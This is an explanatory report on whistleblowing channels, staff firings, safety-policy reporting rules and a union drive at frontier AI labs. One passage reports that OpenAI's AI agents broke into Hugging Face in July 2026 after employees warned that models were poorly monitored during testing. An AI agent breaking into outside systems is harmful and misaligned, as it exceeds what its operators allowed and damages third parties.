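Karl Koch and Maximilian Nebl, both former technology entrepreneurs, run AIWI, and a German whistleblower charity hosts it. AIWI campaigns for AI companies to publish their policies, so it has an interest in praising one that did. It also discussed its advice with OpenAI's leadership before assessing the revised policy. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the advice arrived, so it is hard to know how many of the changes were due to AIWI. AIWI disclosed all of this, and most of its criticisms are easy to check against the policy's text.

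### Warnings that reached executives

By the end of 2025, OpenAI had not committed to publishing statistics on its whistleblower channel, according to Transformer, and its 2026 policy contains no such commitment. Most of what outsiders know about staff warnings in 2026 therefore comes from leaks and interviews.

Months before OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives with concerns that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models came out on time, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report based partly on those emails. The employees said the company added no security measures.

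The policy asks people with safety concerns to raise them first through normal business channels, and these employees did roughly that. The report does not mention the Integrity Line. Going to Compliance might have brought in the board's safety committee, but it might equally have changed nothing. The executives had heard the warning and made a decision, so a review of whether the right people were informed might have found no fault.

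NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a syndicated Reuters report, cites five people who described staff complaints about security from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Some employees concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. In 2023 a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote a memo warning that China could infiltrate the company, and he shared it directly with some board members after a hacker had broken in. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he disputed this, saying he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

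OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in security and now reviews its internal tools regularly. It appointed a new security chief in October 2024, so it had given the subject some attention. But in August 2026, the month after the Hugging Face break-in, it reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. The timing suggests that the attack and the scrutiny that followed had more effect than years of staff complaints.

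In September 2026 the company added another way for staff to report problems. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how it will investigate and disclose unintended model behaviour. Any employee can flag an incident to the safety and alignment teams, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, but has set no timetable for complex ones.

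Unlike the Raising Concerns Policy, the framework allows a flagged incident to end in a public report, though OpenAI's own staff still decide whether to publish. The framework covers the conduct of models, so it is of little use to someone who wants to report an executive.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The most detailed account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in Hindustan Times.

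Balesni had been trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose written reasoning humans cannot follow. He discussed his proposal with a director and a senior executive. After OpenAI authorised him to discuss it, he also shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research. Korbak was on the team that worked with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, on its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help, and Korbak talked to him on the company's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

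On 1 September The Information published details of a new technique in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest model. The company began a leak investigation, and its security team asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. The team found that Signal automatically deleted some of their chats with Greenblatt. A week later OpenAI called the three researchers into separate meetings at the same time and fired them. All three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

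OpenAI and the researchers it fired disagree about the reasons for the firings. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni said the company no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that they "do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns".

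OpenAI had reason to worry about leaks. On 13 October the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer charged with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Anthropic's agreement to give METR staff wide access also excludes the design of its models, which is the subject of the leak OpenAI suspected. A company that values its safety researchers may still fire one for leaking a design.

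But OpenAI's explanation is hard to assess, and in Wang's case it is confusing. She said OpenAI told her it had fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, had opened a sensitive message by mistake, and had reported it immediately. A spokeswoman then told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which often protects the employee. In this case, though, Balesni publicly invited the company to write to the three with any specific concerns.

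The Raising Concerns Policy offered the researchers limited protection. In it, OpenAI promises not to retaliate against people who report to an "outside authority", meaning a public body such as a regulator or Congress, but METR is not a public body. The policy also lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct. The company's spokeswoman said that Signal was not approved, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. The people to whom the policy invites staff to report misconduct include the security investigators who questioned the researchers.

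None of this proves retaliation. The accounts do not mention any of the three using the Integrity Line, and their advocacy was mostly open debate of the kind OpenAI says it encourages. California's law might protect a researcher who warned a superior about a catastrophic danger, but a general campaign for readable reasoning may not be specific enough. The title of Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* quotes Representative Greg Casar, but he was reacting to the first press report.

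The dismissals could discourage other staff even if OpenAI is right about all three. In their open letter, they wrote that such terminations "are chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past", as The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. He is not a neutral witness, but the fear would be reasonable, because talking to an outside evaluator was part of his job and OpenAI has never publicly explained what he did wrong.

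The outside evaluations that OpenAI has promised depend on its staff, because assessors need staff to tell them which records to ask for. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, argues that OpenAI has policed its safety staff more strictly than its own behaviour. Koch's criticism also suggests that AIWI's earlier cooperation with OpenAI has not made AIWI reluctant to attack the company. OpenAI replied to such criticism that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It has since run a pilot with METR and Redwood, and METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share. OpenAI sets the terms for its assessors, whereas at Millstone a regulator's order required the company to let its overseer interview staff.

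Korbak has asked for clear rules on how staff may talk to auditors, which OpenAI could provide with little effort. The company could approve a messaging system for these conversations and list the subjects staff may not discuss. Non-executive directors could hire an outside investigator to review the dispute over the three researchers, including the security team's evidence and the researchers' answers. The investigator could then publish a conclusion without revealing any model designs.

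## Anthropic's reporting channel and how other developers compare

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a reporting policy for its staff in December 2025, 14 months after OpenAI did. It covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's safety framework. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), Anthropic handles other misconduct and lawbreaking under policies it had not published.

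### Who can report, and to whom

Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and board members, though AIWI thought it also covered research partners and organisations that test models. Staff can report anonymously through software from NAVEX, the company that supplied the data for Stubben and Welch's study of hotlines. Anthropic handles the reports itself. In December 2025 they went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the RSP. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, held that role at the time.

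Anthropic revised the policy internally in February 2026 and posted the new version on 24 March, according to its changelog. The revision added reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might violate the RSP. The informal option is useful because an engineer often can't tell whether what she saw was a breach, and she may not want to accuse a colleague just to find out.

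The RSP itself contains the minimum terms for the channel. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) these terms apply:

- Staff can choose who receives a report. The options include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer.
- The company promptly investigates, corrects any breach it confirms, and keeps a record of the report and its findings.
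- Every quarter the board receives an update on reports, including those the company did not confirm.
- The board hears promptly about a confirmed report that involves a material safety risk. The company may also tell the public.
- If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient is a board member.

Including unconfirmed reports in the quarterly updates is a good idea because a director might notice that several people on one team had made the same complaint and that the company had rejected it each time. But the RSP does not specify who writes the updates or how much detail they contain.

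### The officer's several jobs

The Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop and release models, interprets the RSP where its wording is unclear, and receives reports of violations. The officer and the chief executive also make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. An engineer who thinks a release broke the RSP may therefore be reporting it to the person who approved the release and who decides what the RSP's unclear passages mean.

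Combining these jobs has practical advantages. The officer knows the rules, can understand the technical evidence and can hold up a release. A compliance lawyer would probably have to ask the officer for help. The arrangement should work well if a team skipped a routine test, but it is much weaker if the officer knew about the skipped test and approved the release anyway.

In December 2025 complaints about the officer went to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The 2026 rule is better because it guarantees a recipient on the board, but both Amodeis are directors, and the rule does not require the recipient to be a director from outside the company. Anthropic may intend to use an outside director, and if so it could easily add that requirement.

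The RSP has no similar rule for complaints about the chief executive. If the engineer in the earlier hotline example worked at Anthropic, she could go to the Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive, but both ultimately work for the person she accuses. She might still get her complaint to a director by arguing that it also concerns the officer's conduct, since the officer approves releases. Otherwise the board might not hear of it until the next quarterly update.

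In the RSP, Anthropic promises protection from retaliation for people who report, and promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. Any agreement it offers with a non-disparagement clause must leave the person free to raise such concerns and to disclose that the clause exists, whereas OpenAI's earlier agreements allegedly had to stay confidential.

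### What counts as a breach after the 2026 rewrite

A channel for reporting breaches of the RSP covers only the commitments in the RSP. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May 2025, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this version with a complete rewrite that separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations if other developers do not. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

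Suppose an engineer believes that a new model can do the work of Anthropic's researchers, and that the company's security is too weak to stop a foreign government from stealing it. In 2025 she could have reported that the company had broken its central commitment, because its safeguards did not keep the risk acceptably low. The 2026 version of the policy puts protection against the most capable states among its industry recommendations. The company can go ahead if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide that the benefits justify the risk, and the company explains why in a Risk Report, an assessment it must publish every three to six months.

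She could still report other things:

- The company missed a deadline for a Risk Report, or described safeguards that it did not have.
- It relied heavily on the argument that competitors' models were just as dangerous, without the explicit approval of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.
- It had a clear lead over every competitor and went ahead with a highly capable model without a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained.

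The first two are easier to prove than a claim that a risk was unacceptably high, because an approval or a deadline leaves a record. The third is closest to the old commitment, but Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether such rules about competitors apply. Missing a goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, its published plan for improving safeguards, is not in itself a breach, because the company explicitly treats the goals as less than commitments.

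*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. It values the Risk Reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. This makes reports from staff more important than before, because somebody inside the company has to notice if a Risk Report leaves out a bad result.

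Fewer people can now do that. Until July 2026, the company had to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, while the others get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic's reasons, the sensitivity of some material and the company's growth, are fair, but an anonymous complaint about a redacted passage would narrow the search for its author to the people who had read the unredacted report.

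Breaking a published safety framework is illegal in California. Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub, a web page on its safety practices, that it wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025 to comply with that law. The published reporting policy covers breaches of the RSP, which remains voluntary. An employee who suspects a breach of the legally binding Frontier Compliance Framework may have to rely on procedures that outsiders cannot read, unless the same event also breaches the RSP. She can also go to California's Attorney General.

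### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. Its main power is to elect directors, eventually a majority of the board. Under the terms Anthropic announced in 2023, the trustees choose their own successors, although a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trustees are therefore much more independent of the chief executive than his subordinates are, but they do not represent employees, who have no vote.

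Anthropic briefs the Trust regularly on its risk assessments. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and the reviewers Anthropic chooses need the Trust's approval. At Millstone the nuclear regulator had similar control over who oversaw the plant's concerns programme.

The RSP does not list the trustees among the people who receive reports of noncompliance. Employees can criticise a Risk Report during an internal review. After approving the report, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must pass this feedback to the board and the Trust, so the trustees receive the criticism from the two people whose decision it concerns. Anthropic could give the trustees their own address for complaints, or send every complaint about an executive to a director whom the Trust elected.

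### The campaign for published policies

AIWI, the group that later assessed OpenAI's revised policy, began its Publish Your Policies campaign in July 2025. In *AI Companies*, it asked developers to publish their complete whistleblowing policies, including who is protected, what they can report, how investigations work and how to report outside the company. More than 35 people and organisations signed. One AI company responded with a cease-and-desist letter, according to Transformer, but Koch declined to name it.

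AIWI praised Anthropic for publishing without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That is slightly generous, because a California law requiring large developers to have an internal channel took effect two weeks later. The law did not, however, require them to publish anything. AIWI also thought Anthropic was the first frontier developer to commit publicly to monitoring how well its channel worked.

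It left several questions for later, including how the published policy fitted with the unpublished ones, how far research partners were covered, and which law Anthropic had in mind when it described internal reports about the RSP as legally protected. An employee who reports a minor breach of a voluntary policy may have no statutory protection and would then have to rely on the company's promise.

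AIWI also cites SEC figures on the risk of reporting internally. About 75 per cent of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had reported internally first, but internal reporters accounted for 95 per cent of documented retaliation cases. The two figures describe different groups, so they allow only a rough comparison. If the groups were the same, those who reported internally first would have been about six times as likely as the others to suffer retaliation. Some of the gap is to be expected, because a company cannot easily punish someone when it does not know that she has gone to a regulator.

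Anthropic staff have answered doubts about the reporting channel in online discussions. One reply was that an employee with a concern would in practice just post it in a suitable Slack channel. Another was that a published document means little unless the company upholds it, and that Anthropic does. Both may be true, but outsiders cannot check them.

AIWI's campaign ratings cover only how open a company is about its whistleblowing system. To reach the second level of transparency, a company must publish how often staff use the channel and what happens to their reports, as well as its policy. By December 2025, Anthropic had given some of these figures informally in a review with METR but had not committed to publishing them regularly.

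### Eight developers compared

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies about twice a year. For its late 2025 edition, five of the eight companies took part in a survey, according to Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. One question concerned the independence of investigations. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) gives the three possible answers:

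1. The whistleblowing function needs management's approval before it investigates.
2. It can start and conduct investigations independently, including investigations of senior managers.
3. It can do this and also hire outside experts without approval.

OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all chose the third answer. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, skipped the questions on whistleblowing. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not take part in the survey.

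The Future of Life Institute also scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items in its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). The items fall under five headings, which count equally towards the overall average. The table shows some of these scores beside the survey answers.

| Company | Survey answer on independence | Overall average | Impartial recipient | Channel for complaints about executives | Independent, expert investigators |
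|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Google DeepMind | Strongest | 4.9 | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| OpenAI | Strongest | 4.8 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Anthropic | Strongest | 4.7 | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Meta | None | 2.2 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| xAI | Strongest | 1.0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba | None | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | None | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | Skipped | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four companies gave the same answer about independence, but the scorers rated their independence very differently. One reason may be that xAI, in its other answers, listed managers, HR, the legal department and public authorities as possible recipients of a report, but no board member. It is unclear who inside xAI would act on a finding against its chief executive, Elon Musk.

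The three leaders earned most of their points for what staff can report and to whom. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for example, averaged 9 on the items specific to AI safety. Staff at the leading companies therefore had a fairly broad right to complain, but little assurance about what would happen after they did. On the five items about investigations, Google DeepMind averaged 2.6, OpenAI 2.2, Meta 1.2 and Anthropic 0.8. No company scored any points for a right to appeal or for checking on whistleblowers for a year after an investigation.

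Some of the scores are doubtful. OpenAI got 10 for protecting staff who responsibly go to the media after other channels fail. It claimed full protection for outside disclosures in the survey, but the protection it cited was for reports to government agencies, not journalists. Another company claimed in the survey that it acknowledges reports within seven days, yet every company scored zero for doing so.

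The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) records Google DeepMind as having no public whistleblowing policy, although the company told the Institute that it had one and pointed to Google's code of conduct. Meta's code of conduct mentions a whistleblower policy, but the Institute could not find it. The Institute found no public policy for DeepSeek. A low score could therefore mean that a company has a bad channel, or only that it discloses little about its channel.

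These scores date from November 2025, before Anthropic published its policy and OpenAI revised its own. A newer edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic again ranked first, with a C+ overall, of the nine companies now covered. In governance and accountability, a broader subject than reporting channels, the best grade was a B and four companies failed, according to the index's summary. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Alibaba, DeepSeek, the French developer Mistral and xAI did not answer the survey for this edition, though xAI had answered the 2025 one.

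The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A policy can keep full marks for protecting reports of broken safety commitments even if the company weakens those commitments.

### Same policy, different conduct

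Suppose two developers adopt Anthropic's terms word for word. At the first, a tester reports that her team left out a bad result, and the Responsible Scaling Officer delays the launch and has the test repeated. At the second, a tester makes the same report, but the officer decides that afternoon that the test was optional, and her next performance review is poor. Both companies would get the same score for their policies, and both could truthfully choose the strongest survey answer, because neither officer needed permission to investigate.

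Published statistics would help somewhat, but a developer with a few thousand staff might receive only a handful of serious safety reports a year. A confirmation rate based on five cases would mean little, and publishing the details might identify the people who reported. Soltes learned more about company hotlines by contacting them, though his method tests only whether somebody answers. The best evidence would come from an outsider who read the case files and spoke to the people who made the reports, as the overseer did at Millstone.

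Anthropic has committed to commissioning an outside review about once a year that could partly serve this purpose. The reviewer will examine whether Anthropic followed the RSP's main procedures, and could check that each report led to a prompt investigation and appeared in the next update to the board. But the review covers only procedure, so it would not assess whether an investigator reached the right conclusion. The RSP also does not require Anthropic to publish the findings or get the Trust's approval for the reviewer.

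## Google DeepMind: a union drive and a lifetime ban on criticism

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the rules of their own reporting channels and can change them. London staff at Google DeepMind, the Google division that develops the Gemini models, want an organisation independent of management and have turned to two outside unions. According to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026), theirs would be the first union at a frontier AI lab.

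### From Maven to Nimbus

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned. Google gave up the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Staff won this without a union, because the resignations and bad publicity did Google more harm than the contract was worth. But management could withdraw the promise without asking staff, and did so in February 2025.

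Google workers founded the Alphabet Workers Union in January 2021 as part of the Communications Workers of America. It admits contractors as well as staff, and began with a few hundred members at a company with well over 100,000 employees. American law requires an employer to bargain with a union only if the union has majority support in a bargaining unit. The Alphabet Workers Union has never shown such support across the company, so Alphabet, Google's parent company, has no duty to negotiate with it over employees' pay. The union can still campaign on any subject. It has won votes among small groups of contractors, including people who worked on YouTube Music for the outsourcing firm Cognizant, but Google refused to bargain with them, arguing that it was not their employer.

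In April 2024 employees occupied Google offices in New York and California to protest Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google kept the contract and fired about 50 people. It said all of them had taken part in disruption, which the organisers disputed. Occupying an office is easier to punish than signing a petition, so the two protests are not directly comparable. But current and former employees told Nolan that staff had also lost leverage since 2018 because of layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry.

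### The request and the refusal

In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Around the same time, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted by 98 per cent to seek recognition. Only union members could vote, so the percentage does not measure support among all the office's staff. Google pointed out that employees as a whole had not voted.

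In early May the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, a large general union, asked Google to recognise them jointly. Google had ten working days to answer. On 19 May it declined but offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service, according to the CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Google told staff in an email that the talks might lead to a formal vote and that joining a union would not affect how it treated them, according to tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu*, which relays a Guardian report.

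The assurance may not have convinced everyone. A DeepMind researcher of Palestinian origin, who belongs to the CWU's technology branch, has brought a legal claim that Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its work for Israel. Google disputes his account.

Talks normally last 20 working days, and the two sides can agree to extend them (Muvija M, Reuters, 2026). Without an extension, the unions could have applied from about mid-June to the Central Arbitration Committee, which also handled the Boots dispute. They applied on 12 November. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report, gives both sides' views of the talks. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, said management had left them to human resources and labour relations staff, who treated them as a "box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in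 good faith and had listened to opponents of the union as well as supporters. They could both be right, because a company can take part politely in every meeting through staff who have no authority to make concessions.

The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) records an earlier application by the same two unions at Google UK, but the company still had no recognised union in Britain in May 2026.

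*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that, as of 1 December, a ballot at DeepMind was expected soon but had no announced date. The article relies mainly on union supporters and appeared in a newsletter owned by the Worker Agency, an advocacy firm, so it is more useful for understanding the organisers' plans than management's thinking.

### How a union wins recognition

The statutory procedure has these steps:

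1. The union writes to the employer and names the group of workers it wants to represent. It must hold a certificate of independence, and the employer must have at least 21 workers.
2. The employer has ten working days to accept, refuse or offer talks. An offer of talks opens the period of 20 working days.
3. If the talks fail, the union applies to the Central Arbitration Committee and shows that enough of the group are members. The standard threshold is 10 per cent.
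4. The two sides try to agree on the bargaining unit. If they cannot, the committee chooses one, mainly by asking whether it is compatible with effective management.
5. If most of the unit already belong to the union, the committee normally grants recognition without a vote. Otherwise an independent person runs a secret ballot, and the employer must give the union access to the voters.
6. If the union wins, the two sides have 30 working days to agree on how they will bargain. If they fail, the committee can impose a legally binding method.

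A binding method can force Google to meet the unions and exchange proposals, but not to accept any of them. If the unions lost, they would normally have to wait three years before applying again for much the same group.

Estimates of the DeepMind unit's size range from about 1,000 to 1,200 people. Bot Mutiny describes them as staff in product-focused roles. Google could dispute that boundary at the fourth step. If it persuaded the committee to add several hundred employees from teams where the CWU had never recruited, the unions would have many more voters to win over. A similar dispute at Boots helped delay the vote there.

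The Employment Rights Act 2025 made the third and fifth steps easier for unions. Before the Act, a union applying to the committee also had to convince it that most of the unit would probably favour recognition. The union now needs only the required membership, which at 10 per cent would be 120 people in a unit of 1,200. Ministers can lower this threshold to as little as 2 per cent.

The change to the ballot matters more. A union used to need a majority of the votes cast and the support of at least 40 per cent of the unit. The Act removed the second condition, so, as Steinhorn reports, the unions at DeepMind will win if more people vote yes than no. If 400 of 1,200 staff voted yes and 300 voted no, the unions would win, whereas under the old rule they would have needed at least 480 yes votes.

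| Yes | No | Yes votes as a share of all 1,200 staff | Old rule | New rule |
|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| 301 | 300 | 25% | Unions lose | Unions win |
| 400 | 300 | 33% | Unions lose | Unions win |
| 480 | 300 | 40% | Unions win | Unions win |

The organisers hope that more than half the office will vote and that most of those voters will back them. The first row shows the narrowest result that would satisfy them.

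The old rule effectively counted people who were busy or indifferent as opponents. It also gave real opponents a reason not to vote, since a low turnout made 40 per cent harder to reach. Under the new rule, opponents have to vote no. Some employees may reasonably object that a quarter of the staff could choose a representative for everyone. A union that wins narrowly on a low turnout will also struggle to persuade management that the staff would support it in a dispute.

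The new rule would not have helped the union at Rockstar Games, the maker of Grand Theft Auto. Its British staff voted against recognition in November 2026 by 1,163 to 381, on a turnout of 93.2 per cent, according to GamesRadar+'s *Following GTA 6 release, Rockstar workers vote against union recognition deal*. The vote is weak evidence about how DeepMind staff would vote, because it took place around the release of Rockstar's biggest game in years and the campaign concerned matters such as overtime and pay transparency. But it is a good reason not to assume that a whole office shares the enthusiasm of a union's members.

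### What the unions could bargain over

DeepMind's organisers want much more than better pay. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists these demands:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military;
- the return of the promise on weapons and surveillance that Google dropped in 2025;
- an independent body to oversee ethics;
- a right for individuals to refuse, on moral grounds, to work on a project.

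Google told LBC that it had declined to recognise the unions for bargaining on "pay, hours and holiday" (*Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise*). LBC adds that the unions' request covered these same subjects, and that business strategy and corporate governance are understood to be outside collective bargaining. According to Steinhorn, management now argues that staff cannot use bargaining to decide which contracts they work on.

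Google is largely right about what the law can require of it. When the Central Arbitration Committee imposes recognition, the employer has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. Google could still legally agree to negotiate over military work. But the unions could win the ballot and gain regular meetings with management without gaining a legal right to raise the issue that started their campaign.

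Of the four demands, the right to refuse work is the closest to an ordinary term of employment. Google could promise that an engineer may decline a project for a military customer without harm to her appraisal or pay. This would work well for an engineer asked to adapt a model for a drone. It would help less with Gemini itself, because a researcher who makes the general model better at planning may also improve the version the Pentagon uses. A right to refuse only work designed for the military would not cover her research, but a right to refuse anything the military might use would cover most of her job.

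The other demands would give staff a say over Google's customers and policies. Google can fairly object that about 1,200 people in one London office should not decide alone which governments a much larger company serves. Some of them may want a union for better pay and not object to defence work, so a yes vote would not prove that most staff oppose the contracts. Google also says it weighs risks before signing government contracts and that AI should not operate without appropriate human oversight. The organisers reply that the people who build the models know most about their weaknesses and should not have to rely on executives' assurances. An independent ethics body would address that concern better than a union veto, provided executives did not choose its members or control its access to the contracts.

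A recognised union might still influence military work indirectly. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that employees' leverage had never been very direct and came from making controversial projects more difficult to pursue. The company's researchers are hard to replace, and Steinhorn reports that it worries about losing them. Staff have also discussed "research strikes", in which they would refuse work that might significantly improve core products such as Gemini.

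An employer can usually sue a union that calls a strike unless the dispute is mainly about matters such as employment terms, the allocation of work or discipline, and the members have approved the strike in a ballot. In 1977 a BBC staff union threatened to block the broadcast of a football final to South Africa in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a trade dispute, but Lord Denning suggested that it might have become one if the union had asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. A right to refuse military projects resembles the term he described, so DeepMind's unions would have a stronger legal position if they struck for that right than if they struck to make Google cancel a contract. Even that would carry some risk, because Lord Cross warned in a later case that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into one about employment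 terms merely by demanding a new term.

The CWU and Unite can at least pursue these demands without depending on Google's money or goodwill. Workers at many employers fund the unions through subscriptions, and Google cannot dismiss Chadfield or close his office. DeepMind employees who support the unions are more exposed, and the two current employees who spoke to Steinhorn did so anonymously.

### Google's agreement with Prospect

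On 2 November, ten days before the DeepMind unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, another union, Prospect, announced a deal with Google. Prospect represents professional and technical workers, and may now recruit in Google's British offices and contact staff online. Google has more than 7,000 British staff, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026). The agreement does not cover DeepMind, where a separate arrangement is expected, according to *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*, UA.News' summary of a Guardian report.

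Prospect obtained access to employees but not recognition, so Google does not have to negotiate with it. The union hopes to sign up enough members to seek recognition later. It wants a say over pay, flexible working and how the company introduces AI.

*Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* (Kelly, 2026) reports a spokesperson's statement that Google made the agreement to comply with new legislation. Since 30 October, unions have had a legal right of access to workplaces, and employers that keep refusing can face fines of up to £500,000. The new law is enough to explain the timing. Meta had also signed a similar agreement with Prospect in September, before the right took effect and without a comparable dispute over an AI lab. The timing alone is therefore no reason to think Google wanted to weaken the CWU.

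The agreement could still affect the unions' position at Google, whatever the company intended. Staff outside DeepMind now have an easy way to meet Prospect's organisers. If the CWU had to wait longer for access or accept worse terms, some employees might join Prospect because it seemed more practical, while others might avoid it because management seemed to prefer it. Google could prevent much of this by offering every independent union the same access. The terms it gives the CWU at DeepMind will be better evidence of how it treats rival unions than its agreement with Prospect is.

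Google also told Kelly that the deal built on its work with "internal employee representative groups" and preserved "direct dialogue" with staff. Such groups can be useful, but the first phrase could describe anything from an elected consultation committee to people whom managers invite to a monthly meeting. To judge a group's independence, an employee would need to know who picks its members, who sets its agenda and whether executives can close it.

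A group could be thoroughly dependent on Google without legally harming the unions. The staff association at Boots blocked its rival because Boots had formally recognised the association as a union, and a group without that recognition would not block the DeepMind application. The practical risk is that Google might answer a demand for bargaining by pointing to its existing conversations with groups it controls. Employees may prefer those conversations, but they would have a better basis for that preference if the groups had elected members who could criticise management and publish their own minutes.

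### The lifetime clause

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in DeepMind's London office, took part in the union drive before she resigned over Google's military work. On 21 October 2026 she told the BBC that her contract barred her from criticising Google for life. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had left earlier that month, posted the clause online the same day. He had signed it in 2024 as part of a confidentiality agreement, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Kirsch said it forbade any criticism and made no exception for whistleblowing.

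Other DeepMind staff then checked their contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984", a reference to George Orwell's novel.

OpenAI pressured departing employees to sign its old exit agreements by threatening equity they had already earned. The DeepMind clause bound people from the time they signed it, possibly years before they saw anything worth criticising. New recruits have little reason to argue over a sentence about disparagement and little idea what they might later want to say. Once they know, they cannot avoid the clause by refusing to sign an exit agreement.

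Liguori told Steinhorn that she had found no other frontier lab with such a restrictive clause. This is hard to confirm because employment contracts are often private, but it is consistent with what OpenAI and Anthropic have promised about their own non-disparagement terms.

### What section 43J protects

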